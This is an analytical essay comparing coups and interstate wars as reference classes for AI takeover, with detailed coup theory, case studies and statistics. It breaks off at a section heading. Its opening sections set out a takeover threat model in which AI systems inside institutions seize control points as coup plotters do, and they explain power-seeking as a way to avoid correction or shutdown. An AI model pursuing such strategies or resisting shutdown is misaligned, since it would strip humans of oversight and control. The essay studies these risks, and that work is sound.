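# Coups rather than interstate wars as the reference class for AI takeover

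## What are a coup, an interstate war and a reference class?

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs against the will of the humans who held it. This has never happened, so people who want to judge how likely it is, or how it might go, reason from human conflicts that seem similar. Some start from wars between states. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, appeals to a view common among social scientists that war is usually more destructive and riskier than trade between well-informed parties who can negotiate. On that view, AI systems would rather bargain with people than fight them. The reply is that a takeover need not be a war. An AI system that already works inside companies, ministries and armies might do what coup plotters do and quickly seize a few positions from which it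 can give others orders, while most people stay at home. If that is the better comparison, the destruction and risk involved in war are only weak evidence that AI systems would not attempt a takeover.

### Power for the AI and power for a person

The usual argument for why an AI system might want power starts with a system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend. They will probably correct it or switch it off once they notice, which would frustrate the goal, and control over money, computers and people helps with almost any goal. The system could therefore seek power without malice or any desire to rule. In the same forum discussion, a contributor argues more cautiously that a unified, goal-directed agent with enough capability and no concern for human freedom or welfare would plausibly try to take control. If the agent is not unified, or not completely indifferent, the contributor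 finds the outcome hard to predict. The dispute over wars and coups mostly assumes that a system has unintended goals and is about what it would do to pursue them.

People could also use AI to seize power illegitimately, and when one person or a small group does so, it is called an AI-enabled coup. A general might command autonomous weapons that obey him alone. The head of an AI company might give its systems a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against the systems' stated purpose. The early stages could look just like an AI takeover from outside. The difference is whether the people can overrule the AI systems afterwards, or the reverse. In an intermediate case, a president believes that he rules through his AI systems but could not in fact dismiss them. By the definition above, that is closer to an AI takeover, even though a human appears to be in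 charge.

### Coups and their neighbours

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) compares fourteen earlier datasets and finds that they define coups differently. It defines a coup attempt as an "illegal and overt" bid by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive from office, a definition other researchers have since built on.

Each part of the definition excludes something. The target has to be the chief executive, so the Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over poor food rations committed a mutiny, not a coup. The plotters have to belong to the state, though not necessarily to the army. Powell and Thyne count the 1962 attempt by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, which failed because he could not win enough support among the military. They also count the overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953, which Iranians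 carried out with the CIA's help, but not the fall of Idi Amin in 1979, because the Tanzanian army removed him. The word "illegal" excludes ordinary political pressure, such as a Thai general's blunt advice to his prime minister in 2008 to step down. The word "overt" excludes plots and rumours, partly because the press often misses them and partly because governments have reason to invent them. The definition doesn't require violence or a minimum number of deaths, and Powell and Thyne note that most attempts are bloodless.

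Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of 1991, who deposed Gorbachev for three days, therefore failed. Powell and Thyne admit that the one-week threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They considered counting a coup as successful when the conspirators install a government of their own choosing, but researchers would then have to know what the conspirators wanted. That is hard to judge in a case like Mauritania, where the officers who took over in 2005 went on to hold elections and barred members of the military from running. Counting days is at least easy. After an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne entered it provisionally in their online dataset and promised to code the outcome within a week. For AI takeover, though, seven days is a weak standard. Decisive control suggests something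 that people could not undo the following month, and many coups that count as successes would not qualify.

The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* uses a narrower definition, under which at least one perpetrator must be a serving member of the military or security forces. It also separates coups that bring down a whole regime from those that only reshuffle its leadership. Of the 78 successful coups it lists in autocracies between 1970 and 2006, 40 were reshuffles. An AI takeover would displace everyone who ruled, which is a larger feat than removing one president and leaving his colleagues in their posts.

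Several other kinds of upheaval resemble coups. They differ in who acts, from where, and how openly.

| Event | Who acts | From where | How openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | Officers or other state elites | Inside the state, below the top | Secretly in preparation, openly in the attempt |
| Self-coup | The sitting leader, against the checks on his or her power | The top of the state | Openly, often with a show of legality |
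| Revolution | Large parts of the population | Mostly outside the state | Openly, in mass action |
| Insurgency | An armed group | Outside the state's ranks | Open about its aims, secretive about its movements |
| Civil war | The government and an organised armed opponent | Inside the country, on both sides | Openly, in sustained combat |

Some actual cases are harder to classify. When FMLN rebels launched their first big offensive in El Salvador in 1981, they urged soldiers to defect. The event might have looked like a coup if part of the government had joined them, but none did, and Powell and Thyne class it as insurgent fighting. They also removed 52 self-coups from their candidate list because the leader was the one seizing power. They warn that the same event can appear in different datasets under different categories. In their judgement, 38 entries in a well-known dataset of armed conflicts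 and four in a dataset of internal wars are best described as coups. Anyone comparing the bloodshed of coups with that of civil wars first has to decide how to classify those events.

### Interstate war

The standard catalogue of wars is the Correlates of War project's, which starts in 1816. The project's *Inter-State Wars Codebook* (2023) requires sustained combat between organised armed forces, with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths among combatants within twelve months. Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* adds that both sides must be recognised members of the system of states and must field regular armed forces. A state counts as a participant if it loses at least 100 people or has at least 1,000 armed personnel in active combat. The fighting can be of any length, but it must be mutual, so a massacre of disarmed prisoners is not a war, however many die. The project's original definition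 of a civil war similarly required the national government as one party, effective resistance on both sides and 1,000 battle deaths in each year.

Under a strict reading of these rules, a conflict between AI systems and humanity would never count as an interstate war, because AI systems are not a state. An attack so swift that nobody could fight back would not count as a war of any kind. So the comparison with war is an analogy, as is the comparison with coups, and war is not the better comparison by default.

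Events also enter the two records at different stages. A coup is counted once someone openly attempts it, even if the attempt fails within hours without a shot fired, while a war is counted only after a thousand combatants have died. The list of wars therefore omits disputes between states that ended in a deal or a skirmish, so a researcher studying how often states choose to bargain has to look for those disputes elsewhere.

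### One event, many classes

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate the probability or character of a new one. The base rate is how often an outcome occurs within that set, so if *k* of *n* cases ended in a coup, the base rate is *k*/*n*. For events that can happen in any year, researchers usually count country-years, treating each country in each year as one case. A constant annual rate *p* then implies a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T* of at least one event over *T* years. For example, invented annual rates of 0.3 and 3 per cent give five-year chances of about 1.5 and 14 per cent.

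Every event belongs to many reference classes, and the rate of an outcome can differ between them. A wide class has many cases, most of them not much like the event in question, while a narrow class has closer matches but too few to give a reliable rate. There is no formula for choosing the right class. This is called the reference-class problem, and Chile in 1973 is a good example of it.

On 11 September 1973 the Chilean armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende. The coup would have surprised someone who classed Chile as a long-standing democracy and so expected its democracy to survive. In 1963, American analysts had described the country's "longstanding tradition of respect for constitutional order" in the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate 94–63*. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, used historical data and found that countries with longer experience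 of democracy were more likely to remain democratic. He cites work by the political scientist Milan Svolik in which the odds of survival rise dramatically after about twenty years. Svolik's *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014) treats consolidation as a large and durable fall in the risk of breakdown at a definite point in a democracy's life.

Analysts at the time reasoned in much the same way, though without the statistics. *Chile: The Alternatives Facing the Allende Regime*, a June 1972 estimate since published by the US State Department, rated the chances of Allende's removal over the next year or so as "relatively small", and gave as a main reason the security forces' tradition of keeping out of politics. That August, the CIA's *Chile: But What if There is a Military Coup?* (1972) still rated a coup as unlikely, at least before the congressional election of March 1973, and none took place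 before then.

Someone who instead classed Chile among polarised states in crisis would have expected worse, and much of the evidence was in the same documents. The June 1972 estimate describes a minority president, shortages, mounting inflation, farm seizures by armed groups, and politicians who talked of civil war. Sigmund's *Allende in Retrospect* (1974) notes that Allende had won only 36 per cent of the popular vote, but that Congress then chose him by 135 votes to 35. Earlier in 1972, the CIA's *Chile: Conciliation, Confrontation, or Coup?* (1972) had already described developments that seemed to make conciliation less likely. Chile could also be placed in a third class, governments that a foreign power was working to bring down. The US Senate's inquiry into covert action found that CIA money in Chile had paid for everything from press propaganda to direct attempts to foment a military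 coup.

Even after someone has chosen a reference class, the conclusions they draw from it can depend on a few cases. In *Lessons from Latin America*, Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán argue that economic development did not protect democracies there between 1945 and 2005, and that the radicalism of political actors and their attachment to democracy mattered instead. Treisman reran a closely related analysis of twenty countries by the same two scholars. When he left out Argentina and Uruguay, the estimated effect of these attitudes fell to about zero and wealth appeared to protect democracy.

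The coup in Chile does not prove that the pessimists had the right reference class. Something with a one-in-ten chance happens one time in ten, so a single outcome cannot settle which probability was correct. *Chilean Coup of September 1973*, the American intelligence community's post-mortem, makes a more limited criticism. In June 1973 the official estimate had given a successful coup only "an outside chance", partly because Allende had so often survived earlier crises, which in effect served as another reference class. The reviewers thought that nobody could have predicted the coup with real certainty, but that the estimate should have changed in August, when General Prats, whose presence had been an obstacle to a coup, resigned. They also wanted the odds stated in numbers.

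### What a reference class is for

The rival reference classes for Chile at least contained the same kinds of actor as Chile itself, namely presidents, generals and voters. This isn't true for AI takeover, so Treisman's warning that his forecasts hold only if current trends and mechanisms persist applies more strongly there. How much this matters depends on what the comparison is for.

Estimating a probability is the most demanding use of a reference class. Coup researchers can calculate a rate by dividing the number of attempts by the number of country-years. There is no agreed denominator for AI. It could be models, companies, copies of a model or years of deployment, and each would give a different rate. Applying the coup rate to AI would also require motive and opportunity to arise about as often among AI systems as among military officers, and nobody has shown that they do.

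A reference class can also serve the more modest aim of showing how something could happen. For that, it is enough that the steps by which a few insiders come to direct a large organisation have counterparts in the new case, however often such things happen. The argument from the costs of war and the reply from coups tend to address different questions. The first is an argument about likelihood based on the record of wars: fighting is wasteful, so it should be rare. The reply is that a takeover would not have to involve a costly fight, which is a claim about mechanism. Accepting the reply in full does not justify replacing the base rate of wars with the base rate of coups.

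The class can also supply a list of defences, but these are useful only if what stops a human plotter would also hinder an AI system. For example, rulers who fear their generals sometimes keep a second armed force outside the regular chain of command, expecting that its officers will not follow plotters in the first. If copies of one AI model ran both forces, their loyalties might no longer be independent, even though their chains of command were still separate.

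## How can a small group seize a state without winning a battle?

Coup plotters usually command only a small part of the armed forces and would lose if the rest fought them. They rarely plan for that fight and instead rely on most soldiers following orders as usual, or staying in barracks until it is clear who has won. Much of what plotters do is meant to bring this about.

*Coup d'État* (Luttwak 2016), the revised edition of a 1968 handbook, explains how a small group can seize a state without winning a battle. A modern state is a hierarchy of permanent offices. Its soldiers, police and clerks mostly obey the office above them, whoever holds it, and keep working when governments change. Plotters can therefore take over a small but well-placed part of the state and use it to cut the government off from the rest. Unlike a revolutionary movement, which might need its own army and civil service,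 they plan to use the existing ones. Force matters mostly for its effect on the people watching. In the preface, Luttwak describes a coup as "a special form of politics that requires guns as an aid to persuasion".

### From the plot to the broadcast

A plot starts with a few people who trust one another, and it has to grow without the government finding out. Each officer they approach might bring troops or a useful position, but might also report them. A few well-placed recruits are therefore worth more than many poorly placed ones. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) formalizes this in a theoretical model where a group's strength depends on arms, command and proximity, not on numbers. Plotters in the model act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution.

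The help coup plotters need depends on their rank. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), distinguishes coups from the top, middle and bottom of the military. Generals usually lead coups from the top. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead those from the middle. Coups from the bottom come from enlisted men, non-commissioned officers and junior officers up to captain. A general can send troops into the capital through the normal chain of command, sometimes without telling them that they are part of a coup. A colonel has his own troops but has to worry about every other colonel as well as his superiors. A sergeant has to start by defying his own officers, so his attempt looks like a mutiny from the start.

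On the day of a coup, the plotters try to seize control points, the people, places and systems that let a small group direct or paralyse a much larger organisation. In Turkey in July 2016, according to DW's *Coup failure*, dozens of strike teams arrested the heads of the army, navy, air force and gendarmerie, and took the army and gendarmerie headquarters, the state broadcaster, and key transport choke points in Istanbul and Ankara. A headquarters gives plotters a place from which others are used to receiving orders, a blocked bridge or airport keeps loyal units away, and a broadcasting studio lets the plotters address every barracks at once.

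When plotters first go on air, they may hold only a few buildings, but they claim to control the country. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh said that such claims are usually premature and are meant to create "self-fulfilling expectations". Commanders who believe the junta is in charge support it and suppress its opponents, which puts it in charge. Singh calls this "making a fact". A good coup broadcast therefore spends little time on the plotters' grievances. According to Orbach's (2017) summary of Singh's advice in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, plotters must repeatedly stress that they have already won and that everyone important has joined them.

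Over the next few hours, the commanders outside the plot have to choose a side or stay neutral. They know little, and they could lose their careers or their lives if they guess wrong, so most try to find out what the others are doing. Officers told Singh that they were reluctant to endanger their soldiers unnecessarily or to fire on fellow soldiers, and he uses this to explain why coups rarely involve many deaths. Some takeovers involve little visible force. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* notes that the Thai army used no tanks when it took power in May 2014. In the Philippines, President Estrada fell amid protests in 2001, after his army commanders said they would no longer follow his orders.

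### Battles, elections and coordination games

Singh compares three explanations of who wins a coup. If a coup is like a battle, the side with more force and better tactics should win. Singh associates this view with Luttwak's emphasis on speed, secrecy and good intelligence. If a coup is like an election, officers in effect vote for the side they agree with, and the more popular side should win. Singh prefers to treat coups as coordination games, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in a review on the political science site Good Authority). On this account, officers join the side they expect other officers to join.

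He objects to the battle account because the two sides belong to the same army and both want to rule the country, which a civil war would ruin. Once one side starts losing, its members tend to flee or surrender. He objects to the election account mainly because most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They cited their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers, both of which were reasons to join the likely winner. These recollections are useful but not conclusive, since people may prefer to remember themselves as prudent commanders rather than partisans, or the reverse.

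Singh conducted about 300 hours of interviews and studied seven coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 in detail. He also assembled a worldwide dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which succeeded. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) quotes his rules for inclusion, which resemble Powell and Thyne's but require some part of the military, police or security forces to take part. Singh uses the same one-week test of success but also requires the new government to be substantively different.

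In these data, coups from the top ranks succeed most often, those from the middle ranks less often, and mutinous coups from the bottom ranks least often. Singh's explanation is that a general's claim to have the army behind him is easier to believe. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, studied 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017 and also found that coups from the top were much more likely to succeed. However, they classified coups by whether the leaders belonged to the political elite, whatever their rank. They therefore class the Egyptian coup of 1952 as one by outsiders, although it included a general, and that of 1954 as one by insiders, because its leader, Nasser, sat on the ruling junta by then, although he was a colonel.

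The pattern is fairly solid, but it doesn't prove that coordination is the cause. Sutton (2016), in a review also called *Seizing Power*, points out that the statistical case rests on only two correlates, rank and the outcomes of earlier coups. Higher rank may also bring more hard power, since a general commands more troops than a captain and would do better in a battle too. Capozza's model partly separates hard power from other advantages by counting command and proximity alongside arms, and he argues that the plotters with the least firepower succeed most often. But in practice many of the advantages of high rank come together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

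In one of the Ghanaian cases, a group of soldiers tried in 1967 to overthrow the National Liberation Council, the junta that had replaced Kwame Nkrumah the year before. As the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz recounts in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the conspirators controlled the messages that other units received. This created what Singh calls a "fog of coup", which discouraged high-ranking officers who might have opposed them. Singh thinks this is why the attempt came close to succeeding. It failed when mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted the plotters and arrested them. Rabinowitz finds it an odd example for him to choose, since military loyalty seems to have beaten messaging in the end. Both readings explain part of what happened. The fog explains why the senior officers hesitated, but the plotters needed everyone who could stop them to hesitate,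 including the mid-level officers.

### An officer's choice

Singh analyses coups using the battle of the sexes game. In the textbook version, a couple prefer different evenings out, but each would rather join the other than go alone. Officers during a coup may likewise prefer different governments but care more about ending up on the same side as everyone else.

A simpler calculation for a single officer shows how strong this pull can be. Suppose that he gains *w* if he is on the winning side and loses *l* if he is on the losing side. He also values loyalty to the incumbent at *b*, which he enjoys if he stays loyal, whoever wins. He thinks that the coup will succeed with probability *q*. His expected payoffs are then:

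- Joining the coup: *qw* − (1 − *q*)*l*
- Staying loyal: (1 − *q*)*w* − *ql* + *b*

Joining is better when (2*q* − 1)(*w* + *l*) is greater than *b*, which rearranges to

*q* > 1/2 + *b* / (2(*w* + *l*)).

With the invented values *w* = 1, *l* = 3 and *b* = 1, the threshold is 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.625. This officer prefers the incumbent and would stay loyal if he thought the two sides equally likely to win, but he joins the coup once he puts its chances above 62.5 per cent.

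Loyalty counts for less as the stakes rise. If the loss from backing the wrong side is 9 instead of 3, the threshold falls to 0.55, because the fear of losing outweighs attachment to the incumbent. A government known to punish disloyalty savagely may therefore see its officers desert sooner once it seems to be losing, provided they expect the plotters to be equally savage. With the original stakes, an officer who values loyalty at 4 or more never joins, because his threshold is at least 1, while one who dislikes the government, with *b* = −1, joins at anything above 0.375.

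Each officer's *q* depends on what the other officers do, and they are making the same calculation. Suppose that they all have the threshold of 0.625 and that the coup's chance of success equals the share of officers who join. If they all expect each other to stay loyal, the coup looks hopeless and they all stay loyal. But if they all expect each other to join, the coup looks certain to succeed, so they all join even though every one of them would have preferred it to fail. Both outcomes are stable, and the army has the same weapons and opinions in both.

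A broadcast can do more than a series of private telephone calls because an officer who hears it learns what the plotters claim and also knows that his colleagues have heard the same thing and are wondering about him. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Good Authority notes that Singh's account draws heavily on Michael Chwe's earlier work on the idea.

Real officers can also do nothing. Suppose an officer who stays in barracks gets 0 whichever side wins, and he gets the loyalty payoff only if he defends the government. With the same numbers as before, joining is now worth 4*q* − 3 and defending is worth 2 − 4*q*.

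| Believed chance that the coup succeeds | Join | Defend the government | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.4 | 0.4 | 0 | Defend |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.2 | 0 | Join |

He defends the government when *q* is below 0.5, joins the plotters when it is above 0.75, and does nothing in between. This makes the plotters' task easier, because to keep him out of their way they only have to persuade him that they are slightly more likely to win than to lose, not that they are almost certain to win.

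Suppose an army has 100 units, six of which are in the plot. The other 94 commanders all have these payoffs, and none of them wants the coup to succeed. If they put its chance of success at 0.4, all 94 defend the government and crush the coup. If the broadcast moves their estimate to 0.6, all 94 stay in barracks, and the six units hold the capital unopposed. As the hours pass without resistance, the commanders raise their estimates, and above 0.75 they start to declare for the new government. The plotters have then won with 6 per cent of the army.

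The example assumes that doing nothing is safe. If whichever side won imposed a loss of 0.5 on everyone who had waited, the middle range would disappear, and officers would again switch straight from defending to joining at 0.625. In Capozza's model, the winners purge the losers, so fence-sitters act first rather than wait for others. A reputation for savagery helps the plotters until officers fear the junta so much that they see little to gain from joining it. In the simple game, this would mean a smaller *w*.

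### Moscow in August 1991

The attempted coup in the Soviet Union is hard to reconcile with the idea that the stronger side wins. The plotters, who included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined the Soviet president, Gorbachev, to his holiday residence in Crimea, announced that a state committee had taken over, and moved tanks into Moscow. Rabinowitz describes it as the case where Singh's theory would seem least likely to hold, because all the high-level officers supported the coup and it still failed.

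The plotters didn't arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who organised the opposition from the Russian parliament building. In Singh's account, as Orbach reports it, the junta had much more power than Yeltsin and his allies, but they were better at shaping expectations. Yeltsin's side spread misinformation that presented the plotters as decrepit old generals whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. The public and the army came to believe it, and, more importantly, so did the junta. Its members grew almost certain that their troops would not obey them, so they called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

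The junta had therefore lost its nerve before anyone tested whether the troops would fire. In the officer's game, *q* fell among the organisers as well as among the officers they needed. A broadcast announcing a coup makes victory look likely only if later events are consistent with it, and visible hesitation can undo the effect.

Coordination isn't the only explanation, though. Years of reform had given the Soviet press some independence and made people readier to take to the streets, and much of the army did not actively support the plotters. Some of those soldiers may have stayed out because they thought the junta would lose, and others because they were unwilling to shoot at a crowd in Moscow, whoever was going to win. Both groups would have behaved the same way that week, so the outcome alone doesn't show which motive mattered more. *The August 1991 Coup and Its Impact on Soviet Politics*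 traces the dissolution of the Soviet Union that December directly to changes that the failed three-day coup set in motion.

### Capturing the leader

The Soviet plotters had their president in custody and still lost, which is unusual. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) uses data on what happened to the leader in 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. In the paper's statistical model, with other factors held at their medians, plotters had about an 84 per cent chance of success if they captured the leader and about a 25 per cent chance if they did not.

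Matthews counts a leader as captured if the rebels detained him at any point, even if he later escaped, but not if they only surrounded him in his palace, since he could still give orders. He argues that capture matters because it removes the person around whom loyal units might rally and is very good evidence that the government is finished. In Mali in 2020, soldiers seized President Keïta and made him read out his resignation on television at gunpoint. He asked his audience whether he really had a choice, and an officer watching in a distant barracks might have wondered whether he had a choice himself.

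Better plotting probably explains some of the gap between 84 and 25 per cent. A group with good information and allies in the palace is more likely to catch the president, and would also be more likely to win even if he were away. Matthews controls for whether a general led the attempt, wealth, military spending, army size and several other factors, but these are only rough proxies for the plotters' competence. The link is strong enough that capturing the president very likely helps, though perhaps by less than the raw comparison suggests.

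He also looked at presidential guards, small elite units that protect the leader and answer to someone outside the regular military. Plotters had a 55.6 per cent chance of capturing a leader who had no such guard and a 28.1 per cent chance of capturing one who did. In coups led by generals, the chances were about 69 per cent without a guard and 39 per cent with one. In one of his cases, Saigon in November 1960, rebels took the broadcasting stations and the army headquarters and closed the airport, but President Diem's guard held the palace long enough for two loyal divisions to arrive. In another, Dhaka in August 1975, President Mujib had a militia of 30,000 but no presidential guard. Rebel soldiers besieged the militia in its stations, broke into his house and killed him.

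These figures leave out attempts in which the guard itself took part. That is reasonable for measuring how well guards repel other soldiers, but a president also has to worry about his guards, because the position that lets them protect him also makes them best placed to capture him. ADF's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023) describes how General Tchiani, who had headed Niger's presidential guard since 2011, detained President Bazoum in July 2023 at his home, which stood inside the guard's base. Within hours Tchiani had declared himself head of a transitional government. Bazoum had cut the guard from 2,000 men to about 700, and reportedly planned to make Tchiani retire within days.

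In Turkey in 2016, the plotters held nearly everything except President Erdoğan, and DW regards their failure to capture him as the most significant reason for their defeat. He escaped and spoke to the country through an aide's phone on CNN Türk, a private channel that the plotters shut down only after he had been on air.

### What coordination leaves out

Several reviewers accept that expectations matter but think Singh pushes the point too far. Orbach, a historian, first questions the sample. It starts in 1950, so it excludes the many coups in Europe, China and Japan between the world wars. Seven of the eight cases that Singh studied closely are from Ghana, so his conclusions about officers in general might apply only to the Ghanaian army. Rabinowitz adds that one of the seven, from 1975, was a self-coup, in which the military ruler Acheampong purged mid-level officers and centralised power.

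Orbach then offers two cases against Singh's conclusion that ideology hardly affects who wins. On 20 July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the state. For some hours, nobody knew whether he was alive, and many officers believed the conspirators' assurances that the whole army was with them. Then Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler had survived, and even people who had supported the coup began to desert it. These events fit a coordination game. But the plotters and their opponents both assumed that German soldiers would not follow anyone against Hitler while he lived, which Orbach attributes to Nazi belief in the ranks. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers assassinated several leaders and occupied much of the city centre. On the first day, some undecided officers considered joining them. The emperor ordered the army to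 put the rising down, and because even the rebels regarded his authority as divine, their defeat was then only a matter of time.

The officer's game can accommodate both cases, since ideology can raise *b* for a particular officer and can also lower *q* for everybody. An officer with no feeling for Hitler still had to reckon with soldiers who revered him. But the game takes these beliefs as given, so it cannot explain where they came from or why one man's word could settle what everyone expected. Rabinowitz makes a similar point about legitimacy. Plotters may get access to a studio, and find people willing to believe them, because the government has already lost its authority, and their message may fail because the government is popular. The success of their messaging would then be partly a result of political support, which Singh set aside in rejecting the election account. Rabinowitz also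 doubts that a record of failed coups lowers expectations of the next one, since officers can blame the earlier plotters' incompetence, particularly if someone they respect is leading the new attempt.

Sutton objects to the payoffs the theory assumes, in which officers on both sides would rather avoid bloodshed within the army than get the government they want. If some of them would rather fight, a coup can turn into a battle decided by numbers and weapons. Singh partly allows for this, since he considers coups from the middle and bottom more likely to turn bloody than coups from the top.

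Luttwak concedes in his revised preface that plotters now gain little from seizing "the radio station", because even small countries may have a dozen and social media has weakened them all. The Turkish plotters took a major television station and read out their statement, much as Singh's theory recommends, but still lost. Angry crowds surrounded their tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced them. Orbach thinks Singh should therefore reconsider his view that street protests are unlikely to stop a coup. A coup may still be a coordination game when neither side can silence the other, but then civilians take part in it, and whichever side persuades them better has an advantage. Orbach concludes that such coups look more like election campaigns than Singh would like.

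A coordination account also begins after someone has decided to act. Anderson quotes Luttwak's remark that coups are "quite unpredictable" because they depend on the ambitions of a few well-placed individuals, and we can't identify those individuals from a theory of how other officers respond. Anderson himself objects that the coordination game must first be placed in a particular society. In a country where bloodless coups are routine, officers know roughly how the others will behave and what the losers will suffer. In Chile in 1973, a coup was a complete break with what people regarded as legitimate, and officers had much less basis for predicting either. He adds that legitimacy is also usually the longer-run problem for a government that takes power this way. Officers who stayed in barracks because they expected the junta to win have not promised to support it the following year.

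## What do the records of coups and wars show?

People inside governments have tried to seize power far more often than states have gone to war with each other, and since 1950 they have succeeded about half the time. States that started wars after 1945 seem to have succeeded somewhat less often. Wars also last longer than coups and kill many more people. Some of these differences are smaller than they appear, because researchers count coups and wars by different rules.

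The usual source for coups is the list by Powell and Thyne, which has 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, 227 of them successful. By 2023 the list had grown to 491 attempts, 245 of them successful. In August 2026 Powell and Thyne announced updates that would lead to "substantial revisions", so these totals may change. The largest list is the *Coup d'État Project* from the Cline Center at the University of Illinois. Version 2.2.2 covers 1945 to early 2026 and has 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies, which did not get as far as an attempt.

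*Is War Rational?* (Lindley and Schildkraut) combines the Correlates of War list with two related datasets to measure how often the state that starts a war wins it. It covers 79 interstate wars between 1815 and 1991, so it leaves out later ones such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Will there be blood?* (De Bruin 2019) collects data on deaths in 377 coup attempts.

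| Measure | Class | Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Coups | 457 attempts, about 7.5 a year | 1950–2010 | Powell and Thyne |
| Frequency | Coups | 880 attempts, about 11 a year | 1945–early 2026 | Cline Center |
| Frequency | Wars | 79 wars, about 0.45 a year | 1815–1991 | Lindley and Schildkraut |
| Frequency | Wars | 23 wars, 0.5 a year | 1946–1991 | Lindley and Schildkraut |
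| Success of the side that starts | Coups | 50% of attempts | 1950–2010 | Powell and Thyne |
| Success of the side that starts | Coups | 54% of attempts, or 41% if conspiracies count as failures | 1945–early 2026 | Cline Center |
| Success of the side that starts | Wars | 55% | 1815–1991 | Lindley and Schildkraut |
| Success of the side that starts | Wars | 33% | 1946–1991 | Lindley and Schildkraut |
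| Duration | Coups | No average available; usually hours or days | – | – |
| Duration | Wars | Average of 321 days, or 831 if other states join in | 1815–1991 | Lindley and Schildkraut |
| Deaths | Coups | Just under half of attempts involve any | 1950–2017 | De Bruin |
| Deaths | Wars | At least 1,000 by definition; about 85,000 on average outside the world wars | 1815–1991 | Lindley and Schildkraut |
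| Warning time | Both | No figures available | – | – |

### How often they happen

On these figures, the world had about fifteen times as many coup attempts a year as new interstate wars. Part of the gap arises because a conflict must reach 1,000 battle deaths to count as a war.

There have been roughly 12,000 country-years since 1950, so 491 attempts come to about four per hundred country-years, but they were spread unevenly across countries. Powell and Thyne found attempts in 94 states up to 2010, an average of nearly five each. Africa had 169, the Americas 145 and Europe 12. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and then became less common, although 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded.

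It is harder to say whether interstate war has become less common. There have been relatively few large interstate wars since 1945, but the statistical models in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) suggest that their likelihood has not changed in 200 years. Large wars are so infrequent that a long quiet period can happen by chance. The evidence for a real decline is stronger if analysts start the quiet period in 1950 instead of 1945, or if they include civil wars.

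### How often the side that starts succeeds

Of the 880 coups that plotters launched in the Cline Center's data, 472 (54 per cent) succeeded. If the 281 conspiracies also count as failures, the success rate drops to 41 per cent (472 of 1,161). The 54 per cent rate applies to plotters who have already moved against the government. The 41 per cent rate is closer to the prospects of people who have only started to plot, although it still omits plots that nobody discovered.

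Other datasets give similar success rates. Albrecht and colleagues compared six of them, and the counts imply rates from about 40 to 51 per cent. Their own list has 477 attempts, almost the same as the 475 in Powell and Thyne's list for the same years, but they removed 34 of Powell and Thyne's events and added 37 others. They also count a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for ten days, instead of seven.

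The Cline Center's list shows how much a total can depend on definitions. It had about 1,000 events at the start of 2025, and two updates then added 161. According to the Cline Center, 66 of these were events that Powell and Thyne had considered and discarded, and 47 came from another dataset, Colpus. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers reviewing other people's lists, so it is weak evidence of how common coups have become. The Cline Center also counts self-coups, which Powell and Thyne leave out.

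The difficulty with wars is a different one, deciding who started them. Lindley and Schildkraut report that two standard codings differ on the initiator in 22 of the 79 wars. One of them treats the state that took the first militarized action as the initiator, which for the Second World War is Poland. Lindley and Schildkraut mostly use the state that wanted to overturn the status quo, which in that case was Germany. On their coding, initiators won 73 per cent of wars up to 1900, 43 per cent after that, and 33 per cent after 1945. Their overall rate is 55 per cent, and other codings put it between 46 and 62 per cent, but all of them show a decline.

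Lindley and Schildkraut conclude that leaders increasingly misjudge their chances. But some leaders may have had reasons to fight other than expecting to win. Many historians think Anwar Sadat of Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 without expecting a military victory, because he hoped the war would bring international pressure for a settlement. An earlier study that Lindley and Schildkraut cite found no such collapse in wars involving great powers, where initiators won 67 per cent of the time in the twentieth century.

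Greater strength did not reliably bring victory either. Since 1945, initiators with at least three times their target's measured capabilities have won only 42 per cent of their wars. Over the whole period, initiators won two of the nine wars in which another state joined the target's side. Third parties' choices therefore matter in wars as well as in coups. However, a state that joins a war has to fight, while an officer can help a coup by staying in barracks.

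The gap between the success rates for coups (50 per cent) and wars (33 per cent) is uncertain, and it partly reflects how draws are counted. The rate for wars comes from only 23 cases. If these were independent of one another, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 19 percentage points either way, compared with about five for coups. About 28 per cent of wars after 1945 ended in a draw or some other unclear result, whereas every coup attempt counts as a success or a failure. Among the wars with a clear winner, initiators won about 45 per cent, which is not far below the rate for coups.

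### Length, deaths and warning

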